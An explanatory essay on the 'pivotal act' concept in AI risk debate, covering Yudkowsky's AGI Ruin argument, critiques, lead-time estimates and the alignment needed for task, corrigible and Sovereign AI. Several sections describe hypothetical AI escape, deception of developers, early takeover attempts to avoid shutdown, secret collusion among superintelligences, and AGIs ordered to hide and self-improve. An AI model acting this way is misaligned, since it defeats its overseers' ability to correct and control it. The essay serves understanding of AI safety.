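# Pivotal acts and how much alignment they require

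## What a pivotal act is, and the question about alignment

In the debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is a good action that decisively settles the danger from a superintelligence nobody controls, or greatly raises the chance of a good outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the risks of very powerful AI since the early 2000s. He expects such an AI to kill everyone if its builders carry on as they are, and thinks somebody would have to perform a pivotal act to prevent that.

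Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, unlike a chess program, which matches them at only one task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Yudkowsky and his colleagues often write "AGI" even when they mean ASI, because they expect AGI to become ASI quickly.

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, but people use the word for different problems. *The problem with the word alignment* lists six that people in the field call "the" alignment problem, from stopping AI agents from taking over to making sure that AI is good for society in the long run. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a fairly modest standard. He counts the problem as solved even if the solvers could not safely go on to still smarter systems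 or keep pace with extremely incautious competitors. People discuss pivotal acts because such competitors would still endanger a careful developer with a well-behaved AI.

### The definition and why it is "guarded"

The definition comes from *Pivotal act*, a 2015 article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote background reading for the field. The term covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Almost everything people do, good or bad, stops mattering long before then, but human extinction would still matter. An event that makes a large negative difference on the same scale is an existential catastrophe. The standard example is an unaligned AI that takes over the universe.

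Until November 2021, "pivotal" applied to anything that settled a win or a loss, so an AI exterminating humanity also counted as a pivotal event. This confused the question people most wanted to ask, which was how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. In conversation, people had already begun to use the term only for acts that secured a win. That November, an editor rewrote the article to match, with Yudkowsky's agreement. Anyone reading an older discussion has to check which sense the speakers meant.

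Yudkowsky also calls the term "guarded", meaning that he asks people not to stretch it because he expects them to want to. In particular, he expects people to be tempted to defend a project as indirectly relevant after a critic shows that it would leave the world in about as much danger as before.

One of his examples is an AI locked up so tightly that it can only output proofs, checked by machine, of mathematical theorems that its operators chose in advance. Such a device might well be safe. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Its defender could say that it would advance mathematics and that alignment research uses mathematics. Yudkowsky replies that the proofs would go into a large pool with many other inputs, and the situation outside would stay the same: alignment still unsolved, other developers still building. (He allows that somebody may think of a brilliant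 use for the device tomorrow, in which case MIRI would move it up its list of priorities.)

In Yudkowsky's other example, a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher applies with a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic vehicles. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Each link could be true, but Yudkowsky calls this a bait and switch, because the risk of extinction gives the grant its appeal while the work goes into something the applicant already knew how to finish.

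He illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards. A few aces stand for superintelligences, and many lower cards stand for lesser AIs. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. The dealing continues until an ace turns up, or some other card that stops the deal. A voice assistant is a low card. The claim that consumers want voice assistants and have no use for general AI is therefore not reassuring, because the companies that sell the assistants keep doing research, and so the next card is still dealt.

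A card that changes the deck can matter as much as an ace. Raising the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the outcome would still be undecided. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and slowing the dealing by 1% would fall even further short. Yudkowsky also imagines a joker that keeps every ace from ever being drawn. He grants that it would matter enormously but won't call it good without further argument, presumably because it shuts out the red aces too. He sets no exact threshold between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, so people can reasonably disagree about cases in between.

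### What is on the list

Yudkowsky's list of potential pivotal acts starts with enhancing human intelligence enough that the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. Everything else on the list relies on a task AI, a powerful AI that does limited tasks for its operators and has no aims of its own for the world. Such an AI might prevent any hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. It might upload human researchers, copying their minds onto computers and running them at great speed. Or it might design nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) that gives its operators a direct way to carry out one of the other acts.

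The non-examples include curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture in mathematics, both with the comment "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem". Making a billion dollars on the stock market doesn't count either, nor does an extremely expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very smart.

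Yudkowsky treats two cases as borderline. One is a widely used gene therapy that brings everybody up to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120. The other is a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. He doesn't explain why he puts the government there. The placement is slightly strange, because monitoring that kept working would prevent hostile superintelligences, which is on the main list. He probably doubts that it would keep working, but that doubt is about institutions and has little to do with how well anybody can align an AI.

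The first item on Yudkowsky's list, human enhancement, needs no AI, although most later writers assume that a powerful AI carries out the act. In AISafety.info's explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?*, the typical pivotal act "uses powerful AI to take some unilateral action", usually to delay AI progress or limit who can build dangerous systems. According to the same page, Yudkowsky has stressed that he meant acts that involve powerful AI, but that doesn't fit human enhancement. The word "unilateral" is also an addition, since the Arbital definition concerns the size and direction of the effect and sets no condition on who acts or whether anyone else agreed. For many people, this addition has replaced the definition. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, finds that many take the term to mean some dystopian version of "deploy AGI to take over the world".

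The concept came to be mainly about AI for a fairly good reason. Arbital ties the pivotal act to the design problem of finding an act such that an AI that could do it, but not various other things, would be much safer to build. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it are both safe, but neither will save the world. Most of the interesting tasks seem to require general intelligence, and an AI with general intelligence can do a great deal besides the task.

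### Delay, and the complaint about loose usage

For years hardly anyone used the term. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, recalls first hearing it discussed in 2020, and then constantly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. He posts on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion takes place, and suspects that people picked up the term from context without reading the article. He complains that they now apply it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay alone leaves the underlying situation unchanged.

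A commenter under the post partly defended delay, arguing that it can be pivotal if a second plan turns the extra years into a good outcome. A six-year delay is enough, for example, if some other project is sure to succeed provided humanity survives that long. Without such a project, the delay has to last as long as turns out to be necessary, and the commenter took Yudkowsky's own examples to be open-ended in this way. Another commenter's favourite two-part plan was to delay AGI by ten years and use that time to solve alignment. This commenter expected alignment to get a lot easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not so easy that OpenAI's lead at the time, which they put at about six months, would be long enough. Raemon answered that the people he had in mind had no second part to their plan, and that they seemed not to have realised this until he pointed it out in person.

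Some readers would have preferred to drop the term. One thought that it artificially divides actions into decisive ones and all the rest, and nudges people towards heroics. Another proposed "gigayear benefit", which is awkward enough that people would be unlikely to reuse it for something else. A third was annoyed by the appeal to what "AI alignment researchers" now mean by the word, and guessed that this meant about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. That guess may well be right, and nobody has to adopt a small institute's usage. But the strict sense is more useful for asking how much alignment a pivotal act requires. In the loose sense, the act may require none, since a strike or an electricity shortage might delay AGI by a year.

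### "Burn all GPUs"

The best-known example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. Yudkowsky (2022) uses the example in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects AGI to be lethal. He argues that whoever first has an AGI must use it to stop others from building an unaligned one, and must do so soon, because he expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. He does not advocate burning GPUs. The example is meant to show, with what he considers a slight overestimate, how capable an AI would have to be to keep anyone else from ending the world six months or three years later.

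He chose an example he doesn't believe in for a tactical reason. Every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public will consider, and he expects that to continue. If he named an act he favoured, people would argue about whether he should be allowed to favour it. He also thinks burning GPUs would be a poor choice technically, because the machines that did it would have to find chips throughout an open and very complicated world, which would make them needlessly hard to align.

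The example is useful for testing alignment proposals. Yudkowsky asks whether a proposal would work on a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He reports that many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, either because they only suit systems too weak for the job, or because they nominally suit a strong system that turns out not to be easy to align after all. The test depends on the premise that preventing other AGIs takes roughly this much power. A critic who thinks that treaties and inspectors could prevent them would not accept the test.

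Barten (2025), in *We should think about the pivotal act again*, recalls this example and a later variant, in which the AI subtly alters the chips so that nobody can train an AI on them. He objects that both versions focus too much on hardware and too little on people and power, and asks what would stop people from building new chips. This is a fair objection to the slogan but a weaker one to the idea behind it, because Yudkowsky had already said in 2021 that the act would count only if it also kept anyone from assembling new systems, so that development stayed suspended until somebody chose to lift the ban. Destroying the chips and doing nothing more would be another delay of the kind Raemon complained about.

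### Two readings

In July 2024 Michael Soareverix published a post titled "Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?", which LessWrong's index page *Pivotal Acts* lists with about a dozen others. The title's question is open because the purpose of a pivotal act can be understood in two ways, which lead to opposite advice for a developer who cannot yet align a powerful AI.

On one reading, a pivotal act buys time because alignment is unsolved. AISafety.info describes the act's purpose as giving researchers more time to solve alignment completely, and says it may be easier to align an AI for one limited action than to solve the whole problem. The ten-year plan under Raemon's post has the same purpose, as does one of Yudkowsky's examples in Arbital, in which the AI uploads researchers who must then solve alignment and might fail. Such acts would have little point if alignment were already solved.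 Human enhancement fits this reading even better, since making people smarter doesn't require aligning a powerful AI first.

On the rival reading, only people who have already aligned a powerful AI can perform the act. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI strong enough to do it is also strong enough to kill everyone. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers build in properties that prevent this and its operators maintain them. The builders would therefore have to align the AI well enough before they switched it on. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a plain-language digest, puts the events in the same order. Humanity builds a first AGI, and even if that one is aligned, other people can build more that are not, so the first has to prevent them. On this reading, the act protects the world from other developers' failure to solve alignment, but it doesn't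 help developers who have failed themselves, because they would need an aligned AI to gain the time to learn how to align one.

Yudkowsky's writing supports both readings, so quoting him won't decide between them. Whether the first can still hold given the second depends on how much less alignment the act requires than the extra time is meant to achieve, and on whether anyone can stop the race to superintelligence without a powerful AI.

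## What follows if nobody can align a superintelligence

Nobody would need a pivotal act unless somebody had to stop everyone else from building an unaligned ASI. Yudkowsky argues for this in the first four items of *AGI Ruin*. His argument has four premises:

1. An unaligned ASI would kill everyone.
2. Its builders would get no second try, because nobody would be alive to learn from the first.
3. The ability to build an ASI spreads, so weaker and weaker actors acquire it.
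4. If the strongest actors hold back voluntarily, they delay the disaster but don't prevent it.

If all four are true, humanity survives only if something stops every developer from building an unaligned ASI. The argument also needs the premise that at least one developer who could build one would do so. Yudkowsky has written that some of the people leading the top laboratories would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that he worries more about what happens once the technology spreads beyond them.

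### Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky expects AI to pass human ability quickly and by a wide margin. His example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He thinks an ASI wouldn't need factories or an army to begin with, only a moderately good connection to the outside world, because it could persuade or pay people to build things for it without their knowing what they were helping with. He usually illustrates this with nanotechnology, which is the most speculative part of the argument. The premise doesn't depend on nanotechnology, as long as an ASI has some way to overpower humanity.

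Two older ideas explain why an ASI would want to kill people. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI isn't automatically kind. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as getting more resources and preventing interference. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could kill people without hating them, because it can make paperclips out of their atoms.

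Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the lack of a second try. Developers can learn a lot from weak systems, which won't kill anyone if they go wrong. But at some level of ability, a system could escape onto the internet, manipulate its operators or build something smarter than itself on hacked machines. He calls the first run of a system at that level the "first critical try", because if the system is unaligned, nobody will be able to try again.

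Scientists normally get many tries at a problem. For decades, people who built neural networks used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and work badly in networks with many layers. Eventually they found that a much simpler function, the ReLU, works better. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Yudkowsky thinks alignment probably has simple solutions too. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he says, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his argument, "nobody can align a superintelligence" means that nobody can do it in the time available and without practising on the real thing, not that alignment is impossible.

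He thinks the time is short because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. If all the largest companies held back, the rest would take longer to get there, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he saw little sign that even the largest companies were holding back, and he cited Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he described as openly disdainful of any talk of AGI safety.

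### If nobody can align one, and if one group can

If nobody can align an ASI in time, survival requires that nobody builds one until somebody can. It isn't enough for the careful developers to abstain. In a hypothetical from Yudkowsky, DeepMind learns that one of its models is planning to kill everyone but is still too weak to succeed. DeepMind refuses to run the model, and Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later.

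If nobody can align a superintelligence, it can't perform the pivotal act, so something else has to stop the developers, such as governments or a weaker AI. Yudkowsky's four premises establish that this has to happen if people are to survive, but they don't show that anyone can do it.

Now suppose one group can align an ASI. Others could still build unaligned ones. The group could publish its method, but that would help only if everyone else used it, including those who were behind and would lose time by doing so. Otherwise, the group's ASI has to protect the world from unaligned ones, or the group has to perform a pivotal act.

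A gloomier argument, discussed at length on LessWrong, is that catastrophe follows even if alignment works for everybody. The first AGIs will probably follow their owners' instructions, because that is easier to achieve than an AI that acts on the values of humanity as a whole, and because owners tend to like power and prefer their own values. If progress is fairly slow, the first AGI won't be able to stop all its rivals at once. Its owners would have to sabotage other projects through hacking and then monitor the whole world to prevent new ones, and the attempt might fail or escalate into nuclear war. The head of a company may not dare to try. A government is more likely to, but with a greater risk of war. So AGIs that can improve themselves spread to more and more owners, until one owner orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over.

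This situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody attacked. When the game is repeated, players can punish an attacker in the next round. But here the first successful attacker ends the game, and the number of players keeps growing.

The claims that the first attacker wins and that stopping all rivals is difficult are in tension, because an attacker has to stop its rivals to keep what it wins. The best reply is that an attack can be feasible and still kill an enormous number of people, so decent owners put it off and somebody worse attacks first. This reply works, but it makes the outcome depend on the owners' nerve and conscience, which are hard to forecast.

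Some readers were more hopeful, because nuclear-armed states are in a similar position and have so far avoided a nuclear war. Every owner of an ASI would also have a superhuman adviser to explain why a race to strike first would be a disaster. But there are only nine nuclear-armed states, and an ASI, unlike a warhead, could be ordered to hide and make itself more intelligent. The argument's proponent came to think that a handful of governments with ASIs might survive for a while but not indefinitely, and hoped that they would use their AIs to enforce a moratorium. Enforcing it would itself be a pivotal act, carried out by several owners together.

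### Warnings from weaker systems

A common objection to the "first critical try" is that AI improves gradually, so developers will align many systems before they build one that could overpower the rest of the world. On this view, the critical try is better described as the last of many.

Developers may also see takeover attempts that fail. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists several reasons why a misaligned AI might try too early. If it expects its developers to shut it down or delete it, it may prefer a small chance of success to none. It may also overestimate its chances, or want something much smaller than the whole world. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan that relies on noticing such signs of misalignment, so that developers who can't solve alignment might still catch a misaligned early AGI and fix it.

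In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith argues that the lack of a second try isn't alarming in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets no second try if it contains a deadly poison, but hardly any bottles do. People also sometimes get complicated things, such as the moon landing, right the first time because they can practise where less is at stake. So the lack of a second try matters only if failure is fairly likely, and how likely it is depends a great deal on whether practice with weaker AIs prepares developers for an ASI.

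Yudkowsky thinks that what developers learn from aligning weaker AIs mostly won't carry over to a superintelligence. For example, an AI can't seriously consider killing its creators and replacing them until it is able to. Developers can train an AI not to do so in a toy setting, but he expects that training to fail in a much smarter system. He also expects a superintelligence to deceive its programmers about its aims. If that problem appears about as early as the median alignment problem, around half of the problems will appear even later. He expects AI's abilities to jump at some point, so many of these problems would appear at about the same time.

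One critic of *AGI Ruin* would get around this by training an AI in a simulated world that contains false opportunities to seize power, and watching whether it takes them. The AI would know only what its developers had chosen to teach it, so it couldn't tell the simulation from reality. This might work for an AI that had never seen human writing, but the idea is much less convincing for current models, which learn from enormous amounts of internet text.

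The same critic doubts that failure is likely. Judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and people often write about their values, so an AI might learn those values well before it becomes very capable. Yudkowsky answers that training corrects an AI's false beliefs more reliably than its goals. False beliefs cause wrong predictions, so training removes them, but an AI with the wrong goal can pass every test and still act on that goal in a situation the tests didn't cover. An AI could also know exactly what people value without caring about it.

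There will probably be warnings, as proponents of the gradual view expect, and developers could learn a lot from them. But warnings protect people only if every developer takes them seriously, and that becomes harder to arrange as the technology spreads.

### Whether defenders can keep up

An unaligned ASI could kill everyone only if nobody was able to stop it. Carlsmith says an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" when it would succeed if it tried to take over the world. He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever having this advantage, by spreading power widely and improving defences as AI improves. If they succeeded, one careless developer would no longer doom everyone, and nobody would have to stop all the other developers.

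But the defenders would increasingly be AIs too. If people can restrain one ASI only by setting several others against it, all of these ASIs together may be able to take over. They could agree to do so, or they could each grab power at about the same time without any agreement, for instance during a war that weakened everyone's defences. Carlsmith suggests making it harder for AIs to communicate secretly, but he expects this to be difficult with AIs far above human level. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. This worry is smaller if one group really does have an aligned ASI, because that ASI wouldn't join in.

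It also matters whether attack is easier than defence. The critic with the simulated world grants that attack is probably easier in biotechnology, but thinks people can reduce this risk without a pivotal act. The critic also sees no reason to expect attack to be easier in future technology in general. But an attacker needs only one field where attack is easier. Defenders also have to obey the law and keep people alive, while an attacker may not care about either. For example, an AI that didn't mind losing most of the population could provoke a nuclear war long before anyone had made computer networks and the rest of society much harder to attack.

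The best evidence so far comes from computer security. Closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, are ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good open model. They would be using a lead without stopping anyone. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

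Repairs take time to reach users, however. The research organisation Epoch AI lists, on its *Open-weight models* page, an October 2026 report on attacks against the Firefox browser. For six releases, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders with the better model can therefore still lose if they take longer to deliver a repair than attackers take to study it. This is weak evidence about a contest between ASIs, because an ASI might write software without such weaknesses.

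If defence keeps up with offence, Yudkowsky's argument fails, because careless developers would no longer endanger everyone. But defence would have to keep up in every field where an attack could kill everyone, and nobody has shown that it would.

### AIs that succeed or fail together

The critic of *AGI Ruin* gives another reason to doubt that anyone needs a pivotal act. Developers mostly use similar methods and data, so their AIs may turn out to be similar. If one group's ASI is aligned, the others probably are as well.

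Suppose, for illustration, that every project has a 90% chance of aligning its ASI. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is 59% with five projects and only 12% with twenty. If they all use the same method, and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance stays at 90% however many projects there are. Yudkowsky's worry about the spread of the technology is therefore strongest when the projects differ.

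If nobody can align an ASI, though, similarity doesn't help, because every project fails for the same reason. Similarity also makes several AIs more likely to turn on people at once. Carlsmith points out that one AI's open attempt to seize power could prompt others to join in, even if they had never communicated.

A few large companies that read the same papers and hire each other's staff could plausibly be similar. This is less plausible for everyone who downloads an open-weight model, because they can retrain it as they like. The Decoder notes that people can easily bypass the safeguards of open models, since nobody controls access to them. If an aligned ASI had public weights, some copies might not stay aligned for long. Yudkowsky's doubts about whoever comes after the leading laboratories apply here too.

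### How long the lead would have to be

If these objections fail and one group can align an ASI, it still has to act in time. Its lead starts on the day it has an AI strong enough for a pivotal act. The lead ends when the first rival who would run such an AI unaligned has one too. The group succeeds only if

*time to align the AI well enough + time to carry out the act < lead.*

Alignment work done before the lead begins leaves less to do afterwards. People who expect lessons from weaker AIs to carry over to stronger ones will think alignment could be almost finished by then. But Yudkowsky expects the worst problems to appear only around that time.

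*AGI Ruin* gives six months for one rival to catch up and two years for five, and these figures are fairly consistent. If five rivals caught up at even intervals over two years, the first would take a little under five months. The group has to act before that first rival catches up, unless that rival is also careful.

Nobody has an AI that could destroy the world, so nobody can test these figures directly. The nearest measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher. Between January 2023 and October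 2025, the average was three months.

In another analysis, Epoch AI measured how long each top-scoring model led before a better one came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. None of the 17 models that have led since then lasted a hundred days, and the median was about seven weeks.

The table shows how much time each lead would leave for alignment if the act took one month. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and probably optimistic for any act that has to work worldwide.

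| Lead | Length | Left for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's shorter figure | six months | five months |
| Open-weight lag, Epoch AI | four months | three months |
| The same lag, stricter test | six months | five months |
| Median time at the top, Epoch AI | about seven weeks | less than three weeks |

Yudkowsky's guess of six months has held up well, considering that he made it before GPT-4 came out. Which row matters depends on the rivals. The group has weeks if the other leading companies would run an unaligned ASI, and months if they would hold back and the danger comes from people with open models. Either way, the group couldn't start learning how to align an ASI on the first day and expect to finish in time, unless alignment turned out to be much easier than Yudkowsky thinks or the group's AIs could do most of the research.

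A lead on benchmarks is only a proxy for the lead in the inequality. The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a company often overtakes its own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counted any improvement in the top score, however small, as a change of leader.

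The four-month lag probably also understates the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. However, the private testers often run open models through outside providers, which may make those models look worse than they are. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so a company could be further ahead than anyone outside it knows.

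The index also averages over many abilities, while a pivotal act or a catastrophe might depend on just one. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous of these capabilities. Ten weeks after his estimate, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink, and it may be one. But success on general benchmarks doesn't show that Moonshot had caught up in cyber capabilities, so Amodei's estimate could still have been right.

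Spending far more on computing seems to give a developer only a short lead. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Yet in a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that the technology spreads to weaker actors. Followers may keep up partly by training their models on the answers of the leader's models. They couldn't do that with an ASI that its developer kept secret, so the first developer of ASI might have a longer lead than earlier leaders had.

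Finally, if AIs took over most AI research, a four-month lead could mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now, and the leader's AIs might do years' worth of alignment work in that time. But the followers' AIs would speed up their research too, and a follower who skipped the alignment work could use all of that speed to catch up.

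## How much alignment a pivotal act would need

Together, the two readings of a pivotal act seem to make the idea circular. People want a pivotal act because nobody has solved alignment and the act would give them more time to do so, but on Yudkowsky's account only people with an aligned AI can perform one. Anyone able to perform it would then not need the extra time.

The argument for a pivotal act isn't circular if "alignment" means something different in each half. The act requires minimal alignment, which is enough for a powerful AI to carry out one bounded task without killing everyone. The extra time it buys is for achieving full alignment, which is enough to let a superintelligence act on human values without supervision. Similarly, a paramedic who can't perform the operation a patient needs can still help by stopping the bleeding.

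Both readings can therefore be true, provided developers can reach minimal alignment well before full alignment. *How could you possibly choose what an AI wants?* recommends that a first attempt aim for a minimal pivotal act, and that humanity then use the time to reflect on how to do the rest properly. This plan depends on minimal alignment being much easier than full alignment, and even people who accept the rest of Yudkowsky's argument disagree about whether it is.

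MIRI once recommended a "minimal aligned AGI", and at least two readers misread this as a "minimally aligned AGI", according to *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. They thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible and then deploy. MIRI meant an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed for the act, and aligning even that system might take an enormous amount of work.

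### The bar in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's standard for success is lower than many people assume. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. More loosely, he says that if there are any survivors, somebody has solved alignment. He isn't asking for proofs, certainty, or an AI that shares human values exactly.

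An AI that was certain to kill seven billion people and spare the rest would meet the second standard but not the first. The difference hardly matters to Yudkowsky, because he thinks almost all of the difficulty is in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty. After that, he expects developers to get it below 5% with only slightly more effort.

One defender of this view compares it to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can usually improve a lot. If the errors are independent, running the circuit about 6,800 times and taking the majority answer gives the right answer 95% of the time. But nobody can run an AI thousands of times and take the majority outcome when a single run could kill everyone. AIs built with the same method may also fail together, so their errors may not be independent. A reader raised this problem, asking whether two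 such AIs, in slightly different parallel universes, would have only a 25% chance of both killing more than a billion people.

A better argument for Yudkowsky's view is that if a method works half the time, its inventors must have understood the main problem, and fixing the remaining faults is ordinary engineering. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody has such a method.

The 50% bar also makes sense only given Yudkowsky's forecast. An AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone would kill, on average, almost four billion of the world's eight billion people. Yudkowsky would take that chance because he expects everyone to die otherwise, but it would be a terrible bet for somebody more hopeful. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, in January 2026 lowered his estimate of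 the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If he is right, running an AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone would be at least six times as dangerous as not running it. Stuart Russell, an AI professor, said in December that companies need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks society accepts from nuclear reactors.

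However, a low risk isn't enough by itself. Item 6 of *AGI Ruin* defines success as aligning an AI's performance of some large task that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI. A company whose chatbot never harms anyone hasn't met this standard, because the chatbot doesn't stop other developers from building one.

Carlsmith rejects the bar for a different reason. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he mentions definitions that require only an AGI with some specific and minimal ability and a less than 50% chance of killing everyone, but he finds them too minimal. He wants to know what it would take to build superintelligent agents, prevent them from taking over, and get most of the benefits they could provide.

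In a later version of the essay, Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of not failing. People "avoid" the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They "handle" it if they build such agents without losing control but can't safely use the agents' main abilities, perhaps because the agents are safe only for mathematical research or under very tight restrictions. They "solve" it if they can also use those abilities safely. A developer with only minimal alignment would at most have handled the problem. If the AI that carried out the act was powerful but not superintelligent, the developer would still be avoiding the problem.

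Carlsmith's standard for solving alignment requires more of the AI than Yudkowsky's does, but it doesn't require that the world end up safe. Somebody could meet it and everybody could still die a month later, because a rogue AI had already escaped or a careless rival was about to build one. Carlsmith treats aligning a superintelligence and using it as separate problems, while Yudkowsky, in item 6, counts the use as part of the success.

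### From harmless AI to a Sovereign

How much alignment an AI needs depends on how powerful it is and how much its operators leave to it. The following scale runs from no alignment to full alignment.

| Kind of AI | What it does | What makes it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Passively safe AI | Whatever it can, which isn't much | It is too weak to do great damage |
| Task AI | Limited tasks that its operators choose | Its goals and powers have limits, and operators check its plans |
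| Corrigible AI | What its operators want, for as long as they want it | It lets them correct it or shut it down |
| Sovereign | Whatever it thinks best for humanity in the long run | Its goals are right |

The two middle rows can overlap. A task AI has limited goals, while a corrigible AI accepts correction, and an AI could have one property without the other. For example, an AI whose only goal is to finish one small job might still resist anyone who tried to stop it halfway. An AI for a pivotal act would ideally have both properties.

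A Sovereign acts on its own and takes no further orders. The best-known proposal for its goal is humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought about it for longer. A Sovereign would need full alignment, because nobody could correct it once it was running.

In item 24 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says there are two fundamentally different approaches to alignment, a Sovereign and a corrigible AGI, and that people fool themselves by mixing them up. For example, someone hears that human values are too complicated to teach and answers that the AI only has to obey. The same person then hears that obedience is hard to build into a powerful AI and answers that an AI with good values wouldn't need to obey. Each answer avoids one difficulty by switching to the approach that has the other.

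Yudkowsky considers both approaches unworkable at present. He thinks a Sovereign is far out of reach for a first attempt, because human values are too strange and complicated for developers to get the data and the learning method right without practice. He considers a corrigible AGI less hopeless, though "still lethally unworkable", and the whole case for minimal alignment rests on that difference.

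Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why a task AI might be easier to make safe:

- It can ask its operators about anything unclear, before and during the task.
- It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could.
- The task ends, after a limited effort in a limited place.
- Explaining one task safely may be simpler than explaining everything that people value.

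Even the last of these leaves a lot to explain. An AI that has to cure cancer must know that killing the patients doesn't count. Arbital says that choosing a task AI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky nevertheless advises people to think about Sovereigns first, because they are then more likely to produce a full list of problems, which they can check against each design for a task AI.

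His usual example of a bounded task is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level, though not the molecular level. Nobody can do this today, so the AI would have to be able to invent new biotechnology. It would also have to put the strawberries on the plate and stop, without killing anyone, but it wouldn't have to know what makes a society just or a life worth living.

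A defender of this approach on LessWrong thinks the strawberry task is vastly easier than CEV and about as hard as stopping other people from destroying the world. The same person would give humanity at least a 10% chance of surviving and flourishing if developers knew how to do the strawberry task safely. That isn't very high for someone who considers the task the main obstacle, but people would still have to build the AI and use it for a pivotal act.

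Comparing a pivotal act to the strawberry task may understate how much alignment the act would need. The strawberry task tests whether an AI can be powerful and harmless at once, but nobody would try to stop an AI from copying a strawberry, so the task doesn't test whether the AI stays harmless when people oppose it. Many people would try to stop an AI from shutting down their companies.

A less aligned AI also requires more judgement from its operators. The defender of the strawberry approach admits that this approach is more brittle than CEV, because the operators must choose the right tasks and procedures. Arbital adds that the operators would face temptation for as long as they used the AI. A Sovereign's makers face it mainly during development, before they have any special power over everyone else.

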